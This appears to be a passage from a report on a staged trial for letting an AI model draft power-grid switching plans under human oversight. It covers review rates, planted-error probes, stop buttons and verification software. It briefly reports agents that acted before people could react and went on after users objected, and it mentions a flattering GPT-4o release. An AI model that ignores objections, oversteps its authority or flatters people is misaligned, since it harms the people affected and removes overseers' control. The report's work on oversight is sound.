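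In the advice stage, the model's draft appears on the operator's screen, but only the operator can send commands to the grid. The company records every correction, every rejection and the time each review takes. The test group rereads the approved plans to find errors the operators missed. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), which describes a control-room assistant for the physics laboratory CERN, suggests an easy way to collect more evidence. Operators there would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the system would compare their commands with its advice. If the grid model drafted no dangerous plan in this stage or in shadow mode, the total of 4,200 plans would lower the limit to one dangerous plan every 70 days.

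With limited authority, the model may take a few actions by itself, such as moving a transformer's tap one step to adjust the voltage. The ability to close a breaker again isn't enough reason to let the model open it, since closing it doesn't undo the harm to a hospital that lost power. The model never declares a line safe for a crew.

The company should limit how often the model can act, so that an operator has time to cancel each action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, includes cases in which agents finished consequential actions before anyone could react. In 25 of 42 failed interventions involving less autonomous systems, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. The operator's stop button should therefore cut the model's connection to the grid rather than send the model a message asking it to stop.

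### Why approval cannot be a formality

After a clean month in shadow mode, the company still can't rule out that the model writes a dangerous draft every ten days. That is the worst rate that fits the evidence, and the true rate may be far lower. At the worst rate, if operators approved everything, a dangerous draft would reach the grid every ten days. If they caught 90%, one would get through every 100 days. To let through only one in ten years, they would have to catch 99.7%.

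People usually do much worse than 99.7%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty programs that passed the visible checks. The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

An obvious failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks right after such a failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. But a grid operator might see 200 sound plans between two dangerous ones, and their caution could fade in that time.

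Rare errors are especially easy to miss. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more, and radiologists and airport screeners showed the same pattern as novices. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking a system can require more resources as the system gets more accurate.

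Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. When the advice was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of the least experienced from 79.7% to 19.8%. The advice was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than a company would accept from a real tool. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

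Grid operators may catch more errors than the programmers, who caught only 39%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they did not. All four used experts doing familiar work, while many of the others used online workers with little reason to be careful. Operators know their grid and can check a plan against a diagram step by step. The company needs to measure its own operators' rate, which is the main purpose of the test bed.

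#### What might improve the checking

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how an agent presents its work and tested the new design with 12 people. Participants found errors faster but not meaningfully more often, and they were more confident when they missed one. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A grid company might therefore do well to hide the model's explanation until the operator has checked the steps.

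Planting errors in routine work is more promising. Airports in many countries already project fake weapons into X-ray images of bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a rare letter among similar ones. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added planted targets and told them afterwards where each one was. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting wrong breaker numbers may not help operators notice a missing earth connection.

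In the control room, the test group could plant one dangerous draft a day. Software would have to cancel the draft immediately if an operator approved it. Even if operators caught all 30 in a month, they could still be missing almost 10% of dangerous drafts. Planting errors is also not clearly better than having a second person check. In an experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting errors did not improve detection over double screening.

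The most useful addition is probably software that checks each plan against the switching rules and the power-flow equations, because fatigue and overconfidence do not affect it. If it stopped 95% of the dangerous drafts and operators caught 90% of the rest, one dangerous draft would get through every 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. This assumes the two checks fail independently, which is optimistic.

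The company also has to limit the number of plans. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that an agency reviews and better screening halves its error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. If fast drafting led managers to ask for 60 plans a day, operators would also have less time to check each one.

### Which of the forecasters' practices would work?

| Practice | Judgement | Main reason or change |
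|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | With changes | The supplier has to agree, and the freeze must cover more than the model |
| Restart of the clock after any change | With changes | The grid itself changes too often |
| Separate operations team | As it stands | It can judge the model without having built or sold it |
| No degradation in any listed task | With changes | Rare jobs need extra cases, and unlisted jobs stay with people |
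| Blinded expert rating | As it stands | All plans can have the same format |
| Public notice | With changes | Only those affected should get the details |
| Freeze on critical days | As it stands | Storms leave no spare staff to repair a failed change |
| Known-issues list | With changes | It stays confidential and should not become a checklist |
| Old system kept running | Not usable | The old system is people writing every plan |

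The freeze also has to cover the model's standing instructions, tools and reference documents. The company would need either a contract that keeps the tested version available or a copy of the model on its own computers.

NCEP restarts its 30-day test after every fault and repair. Restarting the grid trial after every change would make it endless, because equipment and procedures keep changing. If changes came at random about once a week, the chance of 30 days without one would be about 1%. The company could instead restart shadow mode when the model, an instruction or a tool changes, and just repeat the replay overnight when the grid data change. This rule would also prevent late, untested fixes like those made to version 15 of the GFS.

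A rule against getting worse at any listed task is hard to check for rare tasks, because there is too little data. If one kind of job makes up 1% of plans, shadow mode will produce about six examples, and even if all six plans are good, a failure rate of up to 39% is still plausible. The replay and simulator have to supply more cases, and until they do, people should keep writing those plans. The software around the model also has to reject jobs that aren't on the list, because a frontier model will usually attempt them.

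A separate operations team matters more here than in forecasting, because an AI supplier is trying to make a sale. Blinding should work better than it did for the RRFS, since switching plans can follow a standard form that hides who wrote them.

On critical days, such as those with a major storm, the company should not change the model or move it to a new stage. Shadow mode can continue, because it cannot affect the grid and difficult days provide some of the best evidence.

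Public notice is harder to copy because a public test feed or list of faults would help an attacker. The company can still give its operators, field crews and neighbouring grid companies 30 days' notice, share the known-issues list with them and take their comments. But a list can also narrow their attention, as the NAM's reputation may have done in the 2019 flash flood experiment.

A weather centre can keep an old model running as a fallback if it has the computing power. For a grid company to do the same, its operators would have to keep writing all 20 plans a day, and the frontier model would save no work. They can do this for a month of shadow mode but not permanently, so the company has to protect its fallback by keeping its operators in practice instead.

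### How far have similar schemes got?

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, already uses an AI tool called GridOptions to suggest to operators ways of rerouting power around overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first such tools in a control room, notes that people keep full control, and argues that companies should introduce such tools in small steps. TenneT started small, with a tool that covers only eight substations and plans for the next day (*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, 2025).

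The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has gone further with language models. Its Genie tool reviews requests to take equipment out of service, a step that comes before the switching plan in the hypothetical example. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the supplier met more than 200 staff and wrote artificial test cases, then operators tried each of four agents separately before CAISO combined them.

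In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, an executive at the supplier, reports that Genie is now in daily use. It analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, he says, and human reviewers keep the final say. This is the best evidence that a staged introduction can work in a grid control room, but Khuhro gives no figure for how many problems the tool misses. When someone at a conference asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing the tool with older methods, testing each use separately and keeping people as a second check. The first two recommendations are sound, but the third needs its own test because people tend to miss rare errors.

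Other schemes are not yet in daily use. EPRI, a US electricity research institute, offers a public demonstration of an alarm assistant that covered a single substation at an early stage (EPRI, 2026). *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a scheme that separates recommending a security measure from carrying it out, and includes approval rules, rollback and a safe default action. In a simulated factory, attackers reached the machinery in 3.3% of attempts under this scheme, compared with 24.7% under fixed defences. The simulation can't show whether real operators would approve the right measures in time.

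Some schemes have not been put into practice, including one by De La Cruz and colleagues in which a review board decides each move to the next stage. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) draw on the experience of Swedish agencies and companies. They set thresholds before each stage but treat them as provisional, because a tool's value becomes clear only in use. Provisional thresholds make sense for a target such as time saved, but they are risky for dangerous plans because a manager under pressure could call any inconvenient limit provisional.

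*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Short runs limit the damage from a mistake, but they do not guarantee that the person will notice it.

### Objections

**Staff time.** In the example, reading plans in the replay and shadow mode takes about 225 hours, and 12 operators spend a total of about 1,440 hours in the test bed. The total is roughly one person's working year, not counting the simulator and software. If the model saved 20 minutes per plan, the company would recover those hours in about eight months. If careful checking used up half the saving, it would take about 16 months.

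Models with similar accuracy can need considerably different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. A company should measure how much review each model needs before choosing one.

A check is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. If a plan has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, a 15-minute check is worthwhile when a dangerous plan would do more harm than the loss of 50 hours of work, and an injury or blackout is far worse than that. Quick checks may achieve little, though. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of a financial statement,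 and all of them when it could make nine lookups.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that thorough testing of agents costs too much for most organisations that use them. A small utility probably could not afford this trial alone. Several utilities could share the simulator scenarios and security tests, but each would still need to replay its own jobs and test its own operators.

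The trial might delay the model's advice to operators by five months, or about 3,000 plans. If 0.2% of the operators' own drafts are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of the model's, waiting would result in three more dangerous drafts than adopting the model at once. But if 1% of the model's drafts are dangerous, adopting it at once would result in 24 more than waiting. The company does not know the model's rate before the trial.

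The company can get some of the benefit early by having the model check plans that operators have written. The model would first need to find real errors in the replay without raising too many false alarms. A false alarm then takes a few minutes to check, and a missed error leaves the operator's plan no worse than before. But operators may write less carefully if they expect the model to catch their mistakes.

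**Loss of skill.** Dissanayake and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's old warning that automation takes away the practice people need when it fails. One person they interviewed already felt that AI was making their coding skills "rusty". If the company has 30 operators and each writes one plan a week by hand, that covers 30 of the 140 weekly plans, and the company gives up about a fifth of the time it hoped to save. It should also occasionally run whole shifts without the model, because writing one plan in a quiet hour is different from writing ten during a storm.

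Pressure to pass on schedule could lead a company to repeat the shadow stage until its model passes. A model that writes a dangerous plan 0.5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing in a single month, but a 23% chance if the company lets it try five times and counts only the best month. Managers will sometimes have a fair case for another attempt, because good models can fail too. If nothing has changed between the two attempts, the company should count both months together. One dangerous plan in 1,200 puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.4%, which still meets the original standard.

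An operator should define success before it sets a deadline. Latitude Media reported that CAISO aimed to have Genie integrated by December while it was still working out how to define success. The first measure it chose was time saved. Setting the deadline first is less worrying for a tool that reviews requests than for one that writes switching plans, but it is a mistake for both. The grid company should write its limits before the first replay and publish no launch date until the model has passed the test bed.

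A staged trial should also have a rule, set in advance, for what happens if the scores are good but the operators distrust the model. OpenAI had no such rule when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. In the grid trial, a majority of the test-bed operators could hold the model back until the test group had investigated their concerns and answered them in writing.
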